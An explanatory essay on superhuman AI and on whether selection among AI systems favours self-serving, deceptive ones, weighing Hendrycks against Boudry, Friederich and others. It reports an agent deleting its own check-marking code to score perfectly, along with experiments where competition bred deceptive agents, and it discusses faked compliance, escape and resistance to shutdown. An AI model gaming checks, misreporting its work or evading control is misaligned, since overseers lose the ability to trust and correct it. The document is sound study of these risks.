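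Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simulating single neurons can be scaled up to give a rough estimate for a whole brain. A human brain has just under 10¹¹ neurons. Simulating them all at normal speed would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second with the simplest model, 10¹⁷ with an electrically realistic one and up to 10²¹ with the most detailed. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so they may already be powerful enough if a moderately detailed model is sufficient.

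Scanning the brain is harder. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Emulation may not require a theory of intelligence, but it does require a good theory of neurons, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of how each connection behaves. Neuroscientists don't know how much of that detail an emulation would need.

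An emulated person would also be a doubtful case of a non-human entity. Chalmers expects emulations to keep the basic values of the people they came from, at least at first, while a machine built another way might have quite different values.

### Going beyond human level

Chalmers calls a method extendible if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy of an average brain would still have average intelligence. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably lead to an extendible method anyway, since researchers could study emulated brains, modify them or run large teams of them at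 high speed.

Human brains took their present form recently in evolutionary terms, and under constraints that machines don't share. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if humans were already about as intelligent as anything can be, as an opponent could argue.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | About 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres | About 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
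| Switching rate | At most a few hundred pulses per second in most neurons | Several billion cycles per second in a processor |
| Size | About 1.3 litres | As much hardware as its owner can power and cool |
| Working memory | About four unfamiliar items at once | Billions of numbers |
| Copying | About 20 years to raise and educate each adult | Minutes or hours to copy a file |
| Power use | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts or more for one AI processor |

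A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could pass messages between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

Copying may matter even more for power. In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists copying, faster hardware and easy editing among the reasons AI matters. A country that wants 10,000 more engineers has to wait a generation for them, but a company with one AI system that can do an engineer's work can have 10,000 copies as soon as it has the hardware.

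These figures make it unlikely that the human brain has reached the limits of what physics allows, but they don't show that machines think better. Running a bad method faster doesn't improve the method. A brain also does far more in one step than a processor does in one cycle, because it has something like 100 trillion connections working in parallel, and it uses less power than most incandescent light bulbs.

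### Objections to the idea of superior machine intelligence

The writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), denies that "smarter than humans" has a definite meaning. In his view, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and different minds have different mixtures. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, no machine can be smarter than humans overall. Kelly also expects that a machine that gains in one ability will lose in another, because every mind involves trade-offs.

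The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. If a machine is better than people at every ability that matters in some contest, it is better overall however we weight those abilities. Chalmers restates his case in terms of specific capacities, such as skill at programming and skill at science. This version assumes that engineers will create systems that program better than they do, that those systems will create still better programmers, and that large enough gains in programming will bring some gain in science. He admits that how closely such capacities are correlated is an open question. Kelly's objection therefore doesn't rule out a machine that can outdo humanity, but it makes success in one field weak evidence of success in others.

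The physicist Roger Penrose argues that some human thought can't be computed. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. According to Penrose, a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so no set of rules, and therefore no computer program, captures everything mathematicians can do. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about rules as complicated as those that might describe a mathematician's brain. Chalmers adds that Penrose traces the extra ability to quantum processes in the brain. If Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes.

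Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that computers can only run mathematical models, and that no adequate mathematical model exists of a system as complex as a human brain in its body and surroundings. Learning from data overcomes this limit only where new situations resemble the old ones, and human affairs keep producing situations that don't. One reply is that a machine can match a human ability without modelling the brain, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. This reply is convincing for chess and mathematics, where the rules stay fixed, but less so for politics or war, where a machine would have to succeed in order to prevail over humanity.

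Others hold that intelligence depends on bodies and culture. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules, and much of it comes from handling things and dealing with people. A person raised without language or teachers would not build rockets, however good their brain. But Dreyfus was criticizing programs made of explicit rules, and Chalmers notes that he left room for other mechanical systems, such as neural networks. Neural networks have since learned from a large part of the written record of human culture. But they lack a lifetime of looking at and handling things, and tests of their vision suggest that this still matters.

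### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that human ability is not the upper limit. According to Fortune (2026), AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in mid-2025. By May 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry.

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both formulas have enormous numbers of terms. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's width. The conjecture implies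 that the permanent has no such shortcut using addition and multiplication.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*ᵏ, which equals 2 to the power of *k* log *n*. OpenAI's proof gives 5/4 instead of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the minimum number of steps remains uncertain.

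In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, ranked this as the most important result in their field so far this year. A Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), relays Anthropic's statement that an internal version of its model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It also cites Cambridge researcher Tom Gur's view that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

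Most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, owed more to a human. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

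These proofs don't contradict Gödel's theorem, because each one follows from fixed rules. They do make Penrose's view less plausible, since ordinary computers found arguments that mathematicians had missed for almost fifty years. But mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof without human help, which it can't do for a foreign policy.

The same generation of models was less consistent on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly on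 four tries each, the average fell to 86 percent.

People working without tools got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, even though the researchers had removed those that fewer than three in four people could solve. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the consistency test, but someone with a 90.8 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get sixteen in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. The best models are therefore not clearly less reliable than people on these questions.

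People did best on questions about images and worst on those involving mathematics and following procedures, while the models did the reverse. This supports Kevin Kelly's point that minds have different mixtures of abilities. Errors in seeing accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and other tests of vision show a much wider gap between people and models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models solved 65.6 percent within three tries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as tracing one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, and the best model scored 10.6 percent. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 percent.

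An entity that had to repair its own power stations against human opposition would need to see at least as well as a technician. But the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in July were out of date by November, and AI models' weakness in vision is shrinking. On the image questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 30.5 percent of sets with full consistency, and version 5.2 answered 62.4 percent.

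## Whether natural selection among AI systems would favour self-serving ones

A machine that is better than people at mathematics might still do only what they ask of it. One argument that such machines would end up serving themselves comes from evolutionary theory, and its best-known version is in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. An entity is self-serving if it tends to secure its own survival, copying or resources at others' expense. It needs no selfish motive, just as a cuckoo leaves other birds to raise its chicks without meaning them any harm. Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" in much the same way.

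The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary.
2. Later systems retain many traits of successful earlier ones.
3. Systems with some traits spread more than systems with others.
4. Competition between firms and between states weakens human direction of this process.
5. Natural selection tends to favour self-serving traits.
6. Therefore the most influential AI systems will probably be self-serving.

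Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, retention and differences in fitness, and AI development easily meets all three. Armies, companies and private users want different systems, so many kinds exist at once. Developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked before, so a new model resembles its predecessors even when its training starts from random settings. People adopt some systems far more widely than others. Hendrycks thinks it highly improbable that one trustworthy laboratory will dominate the field and its researchers will decide what nearly all advanced AI is like. He concludes that selection among AI systems is certain and that only its strength is in doubt.

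### From competition to lost control

Hendrycks draws part of his evidence that competition weakens human direction from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and was much stronger but much harder to understand. Developers accepted this loss of understanding because they wanted performance.

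States could face a harsher version of the same choice. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders expect a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if only the enemy does so. Commanders who believe defeat would end their country may accept the risk of losing control.

He expects companies to lose control gradually. A firm checks its AI's work carefully at first, drops the checks after months without an error, and then replaces detailed instructions with broad ones, such as to find new ways to make money. To carry these out, the AI needs a budget, authority over other AIs and the power to hire and dismiss staff. Firms that hold back lose business to firms that don't. Once banks and power grids depend on such systems, switching them off becomes very disruptive. People have little influence over the next generation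 of systems once the existing ones design their own successors.

Natural selection could favour self-serving AI systems without any AI wanting power. But this requires firms to keep removing checks even after something goes wrong, and a firm that has lost a lot of money to an unsupervised AI has a good reason to restore them.

Hendrycks supports the premise about self-serving traits with examples from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males care for every cub would leave fewer copies and die out. He expects unscrupulous AI agents to have a similar advantage. An agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told never to break it, plus some others. Systems that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer.

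### Price's equation

Hendrycks appeals to an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, in software as well as in animals. Harris (2026) derives the equation in a few lines in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

Let *xᵢ* be the share of the population that belongs to variant *i*, *fᵢ* its fitness and *zᵢ* its value for the trait, such as how often it deceives people. Let *f̄* be the average fitness, and let *z′ᵢ* be the average value of the trait among the offspring of variant *i*. Variant *i* produces a share *xᵢfᵢ*/*f̄* of the next generation, so the new average of the trait is the sum of (*xᵢfᵢ*/*f̄*)*z′ᵢ* over all variants. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives:

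Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + Σ (*xᵢfᵢ*/*f̄*)(*z′ᵢ* − *zᵢ*)

The covariance term is the change due to selection. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies than average, and negative if they leave fewer. The summation term is the change due to copying. It is zero if offspring match their parents, and negative if copying tends to weaken the trait.

The equation holds for any population, so using it to predict whether AI systems will become self-serving requires measurements of those systems. According to the equation, self-serving behaviour increases if systems that show more of it tend to leave more copies, and if the people or machines that make the copies don't remove it faster than selection spreads it.

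In animals, copying errors are mostly small. Harris points out that an AI that designs its own successor could produce something quite unlike itself in a single generation, so the copying term could be very large. Average fitness might then fall, in the simplest case because each program designs exactly one successor that is less fit than itself. However, Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

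### A worked example

Suppose 1 percent of AI systems carry a self-serving trait, and carriers leave 5 percent more copies per generation than the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such an advantage for a real AI system. As in the earlier example of a 10 percent advantage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers compounds. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 94 generations, when 1.05ⁿ = 99.

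How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that it lasts three months to a year.

| Generations | Share of carriers | Time at three months each | Time at one year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 47 | 9% | 12 years | 47 years |
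| 94 | 50% | 24 years | 94 years |
| 141 | 91% | 35 years | 141 years |
| 188 | 99% | 47 years | 188 years |

Hendrycks expects generations to become far shorter, because AI systems could modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand modifications an hour, 94 generations would take less than six minutes. But a modification counts as a generation only if it has had time to affect how many copies the system leaves. If a trait helps a system by making customers reluctant to cancel their subscriptions, selection for it can't run faster than customers decide whether to cancel.

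The example assumes that the advantage stays at 5 percent however common the trait becomes, and that the population is large enough for luck to even out. The second assumption may hold for millions of separately configured agents, but not for a dozen competing model families, where one company's bankruptcy could matter more than any trait.

Another assumption is that the advantage is steady. Lo and Zhao use a standard result that when conditions vary, the variant with the highest average logarithm of growth comes to dominate in the long run. Suppose carriers gain 5 percent on their rivals in nine generations out of ten, but a scandal halves their numbers in the tenth. Their ratio to non-carriers then falls by about 22 percent every ten generations (1.05⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.78), so the trait dies out even though it is usually an advantage.

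Finally, the example assumes perfect copying. If engineers find the trait and remove it from 2 percent of the carriers' copies in each generation, the carriers level off at 58 percent of the population. If they remove it from 5 percent, the trait disappears, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. A low but steady rate of correction can therefore offset a small selective advantage, but only if engineers can recognise the trait, which is hard if it consists of deceiving them.

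### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced altruism, which in biology means behaviour that increases others' reproduction and reduces one's own. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and worker ants raise the queen's offspring instead of having their own. Hendrycks examines the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that they wouldn't lead AI systems to cooperate with people.

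**Kin selection** favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads if relatedness times the recipient's gain exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads if the sibling gains more than two. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion still holds. People carry no copies of an AI's code, so helping them does nothing directly to spread it.

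He adds that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people. This is less certain, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule is relative to the average of the competing population. Copies of one model would have as much reason to help each other against rival AI models as against humans.

**Reciprocity** makes helping others beneficial to the helper, either because they return the help or because the helper gains a good reputation. Hendrycks argues that reciprocity between AIs and humans would last only while humans had something to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and very capable AIs might find people about as useful as people find ravens. Samuel Butler was more hopeful, suggesting that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them.

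Lo and Zhao test this with a mathematical model. Each copy of an AI either spends part of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on making more copies. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a fault in common hardware, hits every copy in a lineage, and people help some of them recover. If people help all copies equally, selection eliminates the helpful behaviour even when the AIs depend on humans completely, because every lineage benefits from a thriving human population but only the helpful ones spend resources on it that could have gone to copying. Butler's hope therefore fails unless people direct their support to the systems that help them.

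Selection can favour helpful AI systems if people reward them with extra growth. Suppose helping reduces an AI's normal growth by 10 percent, and people correctly tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones 90 percent of the time. A reward equal to 12.5 percent of normal growth is enough for selection to make every copy helpful. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness.

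Help after failures is a much weaker incentive. If failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping still carries a 10 percent penalty, selection favours helpful behaviour at most 20 percent of the time. It favours no helpful behaviour if people's judgement is less than about 86 percent accurate, or if the AIs' own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. In that case, reciprocity would break down long before AIs had as little use for people as people have for ravens, which is worse than Hendrycks supposed.

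Human support could also weaken if a growing AI population spreads a fixed amount of human help too thinly to matter. Support could weaken further because judging AI behaviour takes effort, and people who don't do it still benefit when others do. The results depend on the assumption that helping people always reduces the number of copies an AI leaves, before counting what people give in return, but most AI systems today spread because people pay for their help.

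**Group selection** favours traits that help a whole group outcompete others, even at a cost to some members. Hendrycks notes that chimpanzees are often kind within their own troop and vicious to others. He argues that groups of AIs alone would beat mixed groups of AIs and humans unless the humans added something. This argument is sound if machines can do everything a competing group needs. At present mixed groups win, because a company without people would have nobody to sign its contracts, repair its buildings or appear in court.

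Cooperation among AIs isn't guaranteed either. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which AI agents played a game of repeated donations over ten generations. After each generation, the most successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not grow reliably among those built on Google's Gemini 1.5, and declined among those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

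Hendrycks also considers whether smarter AIs might reason their way to morality. He says this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for humans, and an AI that knows them acts on them.

### What buyers would select for

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people choose which AI systems succeed, and people don't want self-serving ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that foresighted people select AI systems much as breeders select animals, and may want docile and obedient ones. Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite of selfish. It warns instead of sycophancy, in which a system flatters its users and confirms their unrealistic beliefs. An essay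 published by Human Progress notes that companies also have reason to react quickly when a chatbot encourages suicide.

Boudry and Friederich also think that Hendrycks's argument relies on two different meanings of "selfish". Genes for docility in cattle are selfish in the sense that they spread, because farmers breed docile cattle, but the cattle are still docile. Some of Hendrycks's examples have the same problem. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a job and leaves people unemployed, or if it is so charming that its users can't bear to lose it. By these standards, tractors and puppies are selfish too. If selection favours selfishness only in this sense, it doesn't follow that AI systems will resist their owners.

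Hendrycks replies that buyers are less free than they seem, because a company that prefers a cautious AI may have to choose a ruthless one if its competitors do. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing natural selection from selection by people, since people under competition mostly select whatever keeps them competitive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly warns that judging AI systems by how well they do against rivals may favour undesirable dispositions, because an agent then gains from another's loss.

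This reply is convincing about harm to third parties. A company has little reason to reject an AI that misleads its competitors or the tax authorities, as long as nobody finds out. But such an AI still serves its buyer, who would have good reason to reject one that served itself at the buyer's expense. Competition alone is therefore more likely to produce AI systems that harm others for their owners' benefit than systems that act against their owners.

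But buyers can reject a disloyal system only if they notice the disloyalty. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Harris proves a version of this claim, showing that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its ability contributes, evolution towards maximum fitness produces systems that are both capable and deceptive.

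Stricter screening doesn't necessarily make selection favour honest AI systems. Lo and Zhao suppose that evaluators misjudge one system in ten, and that honest compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent and escaping control by 20 percent. Selection then favours honest compliance only if evaluators cut the growth of systems they judge disobedient by between about 12 and 56 percent. A smaller penalty favours disobedience, while a larger one favours faking compliance because honest systems lose too much growth to mistaken penalties.

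Competition doesn't always erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet Hendrycks himself cites a 95 percent fall in deaths from commercial flights in the United States over two decades, and credits the regulator. But plausible bad advice from an AI is much harder to notice than a plane crash.

### Experiments on selection among AI agents

Pilgrim and colleagues tested this directly with populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions each agent receives. Over 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic questions for pay. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using randomly reworded versions of the most profitable agents' prompts. The agents never learned the rules of payment or how well they were doing, so they couldn't plan around either.

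In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another, agents paid for every token, or piece of text, they produced but lost nothing for wrong answers. Their output fell by about half, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The successful prompts in that market instructed agents to stay silent and show no reasoning. The model calculates better when it writes out its steps, so selection for brevity reduced accuracy even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers.

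A third set of populations had no payments, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. These populations show the copying term of Price's equation without the selection term. Their accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, which could be due to chance but may mean that rewording tends to make prompts more careful. Some of the improvement in the accuracy market may therefore have come from copying. In the token market, selection had to overcome any such tendency, so copying can't explain the collapse there.

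The agents in the token market collected their pay and gave almost nothing in return, which fits the definition of self-serving behaviour. But real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check.

El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that competition for human approval encourages deception. They trained language models to do better with simulated customers, voters and social media users.

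| Setting | Competitive gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents increasingly misrepresented what they could do, and honest strategies lost out. The simulation may not capture the long-term damage to reputation that dishonest contractors would normally suffer.

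Both of these experiments changed individual agents through training or reflection, so only Pilgrim and colleagues' study shows selection acting on a population. All three studies support the claim that competition can favour deceiving or short-changing customers. They give much less support to the claim that competition favours systems that resist shutdown or take resources from their owners, because an agent doesn't need to do either to win a sale or answer an arithmetic question.

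Harris suggests reducing the risk by letting AI systems reproduce according to objective tests instead of human judgement, which they could manipulate. The price per token in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was an objective test, but it still produced agents that were nearly always wrong. An objective test helps only if systems can't pass it while failing at things it doesn't measure.

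## Who controls the copying of AI systems

Customers and regulators can favour honest AI systems only as long as people decide which systems to copy. A company can cancel its contract for a dishonest model, but cancelling a contract doesn't stop a program that copies itself between computers. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection apply equally whether people copy the systems or the systems copy themselves.

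### Paradigm and marginal cases of natural selection

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a book from 2009, he distinguishes paradigm cases, which fit Darwin's theory closely, from marginal cases, which only just fit it. He compares populations along several dimensions, including:

- how accurately parents pass on their traits, which in a paradigm case is very accurately but not perfectly
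- whether some parts of the individual specialise in reproduction, as eggs and sperm do
- whether small inherited changes usually make small differences to fitness
- whether success depends on an individual's own traits or on luck.

Wild rabbits are close to the paradigm case on all four criteria. Empires are marginal because they grow and shrink but have no clear offspring. The cells of a growing body are also marginal, because some leave more descendants than others without being any fitter.

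Boudry and Friederich use this framework to answer Hendrycks, who infers from Lewontin's minimal conditions that AI systems will tend to serve themselves. They argue that AI development is a marginal case of natural selection. DNA copying makes at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters in each generation, and these errors occur regardless of whether they help. Digital copying can be almost perfect, so new variants of an AI system may come mostly from engineers who expect a change to help. Developers also borrow from each other, which mixes the lines of descent.

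Bacteria constantly take genes from unrelated bacteria and still evolve quickly, so borrowing alone doesn't make evolution harmless. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on whether anyone with foresight directs the selection, as farmers do when they breed docile cattle.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. OpenAI, for example, decided what to build and what to release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models.

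Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible. But those weapons would spread because they served the army, so breeding would not give them a general tendency to put their own survival first.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that escape human control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. People could start such a contest by mistake or on purpose. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own successors, so that their evolution would no longer be blind. Natural selection would then matter less, but people would not regain control.

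### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS that AI may soon reach this stage. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major transitions. According to the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, AI is evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

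The paper distinguishes two ways AI systems could be copied. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment and no human sets the criteria. Boudry and Friederich call the first domestication and the second going feral.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the breeder scenario less dangerous but not safe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Breeding cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't make the animals better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is also what allows people to control other species. Each success therefore reduces the cognitive advantage that developers depend on to control AI.

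Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. However, skill at chess is useless outside the game, while a model that gets better at programming may also get better at bypassing software restrictions. The example does support the narrower point that a system can become more capable without acquiring any wish to escape. It leaves open whether training can give a system such a wish without evolution.

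An evolving AI might also do serious harm without being very intelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another example from the paper, in which bacteria filled the air with oxygen through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any system that copies itself efficiently will eventually use resources that people need.

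They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. An animal's genes don't pass on what it has learned, but an AI system could write an improvement directly into its successor or look for useful code that others had written. But they don't claim that a new major transition has already happened. People still maintain the machines that AI runs on, and company policies still limit open-ended evolution. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks adds that the trends they point to, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

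### Parasites in Tierra

Researchers have observed small-scale ecosystem scenarios for decades. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer populated by programs that copied themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* presented the system as a way to study life other than the kind found on Earth. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random errors changed some of them. Tierra deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray set the programs no task and rewarded no particular behaviour.

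*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened. Instead, complex ecologies with parasites nobody had designed appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

A single changed digit could turn a program's offspring into parasites. Each program measured its length by searching for a marker at its end. The mutation turned the label of the program's copying routine into that marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, and they took less time to copy because they were shorter.

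Some hosts then evolved resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, evolved ways to take processor time from the parasites. Later programs could reproduce only in cooperating groups, and cheats invaded those groups. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine.

A program of 45 instructions has no motives, so Tierra shows that self-serving behaviour can arise without intent. But Ray designed Tierra so that only getting copied mattered and any program could run its neighbours' code. AI systems that are copied because they do useful work for customers face very different conditions. Experimenters using Avida, a later platform, isolated each program's memory and rewarded programs for solving logic problems. Conflict evolved there too, and contests between hosts and parasites repeatedly produced more complex abilities.

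### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied evolution to coding agents, which are AI programs that write and edit software. They began with one simple agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the following cycle 80 times:

1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high test scores and few offspring.
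2. The parent studies the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The control program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. These scores are now low because models have since improved, but the gains didn't depend on one model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

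The agents made improvements that a human programmer might make. For example, they learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting it all, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Two comparisons suggest that the evolutionary design mattered. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, and one bad change could hold back later progress when there was no archive to return to.

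The April PNAS paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests and so controlled which agents had offspring. The design supports this objection, because the agents could not alter the selection procedure or the language model they ran on, and they worked in a sealed environment under time limits. Later systems, such as the one in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), continue this line of work.

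However, a side experiment shows how a breeder can select for the wrong thing. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a software tool when it had not. Zhang and colleagues bred agents to stop doing this, and detected false reports using markers that the agents' code recorded whenever a tool ran. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem by deleting the code that recorded the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. Because the procedure favours high scores, it would tend to give this agent more offspring than an honest one that scored 1.67 out of 2. Agents cheated like this more often when they could see the code that checked them.

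### The dispute over breeding

Boudry answered the PNAS paper in July 2026 with a short commentary in the same journal. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which Boudry had published earlier, gives a longer version of the argument. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle and also addressed specific points. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree about how well breeding works and how soon it might fail.

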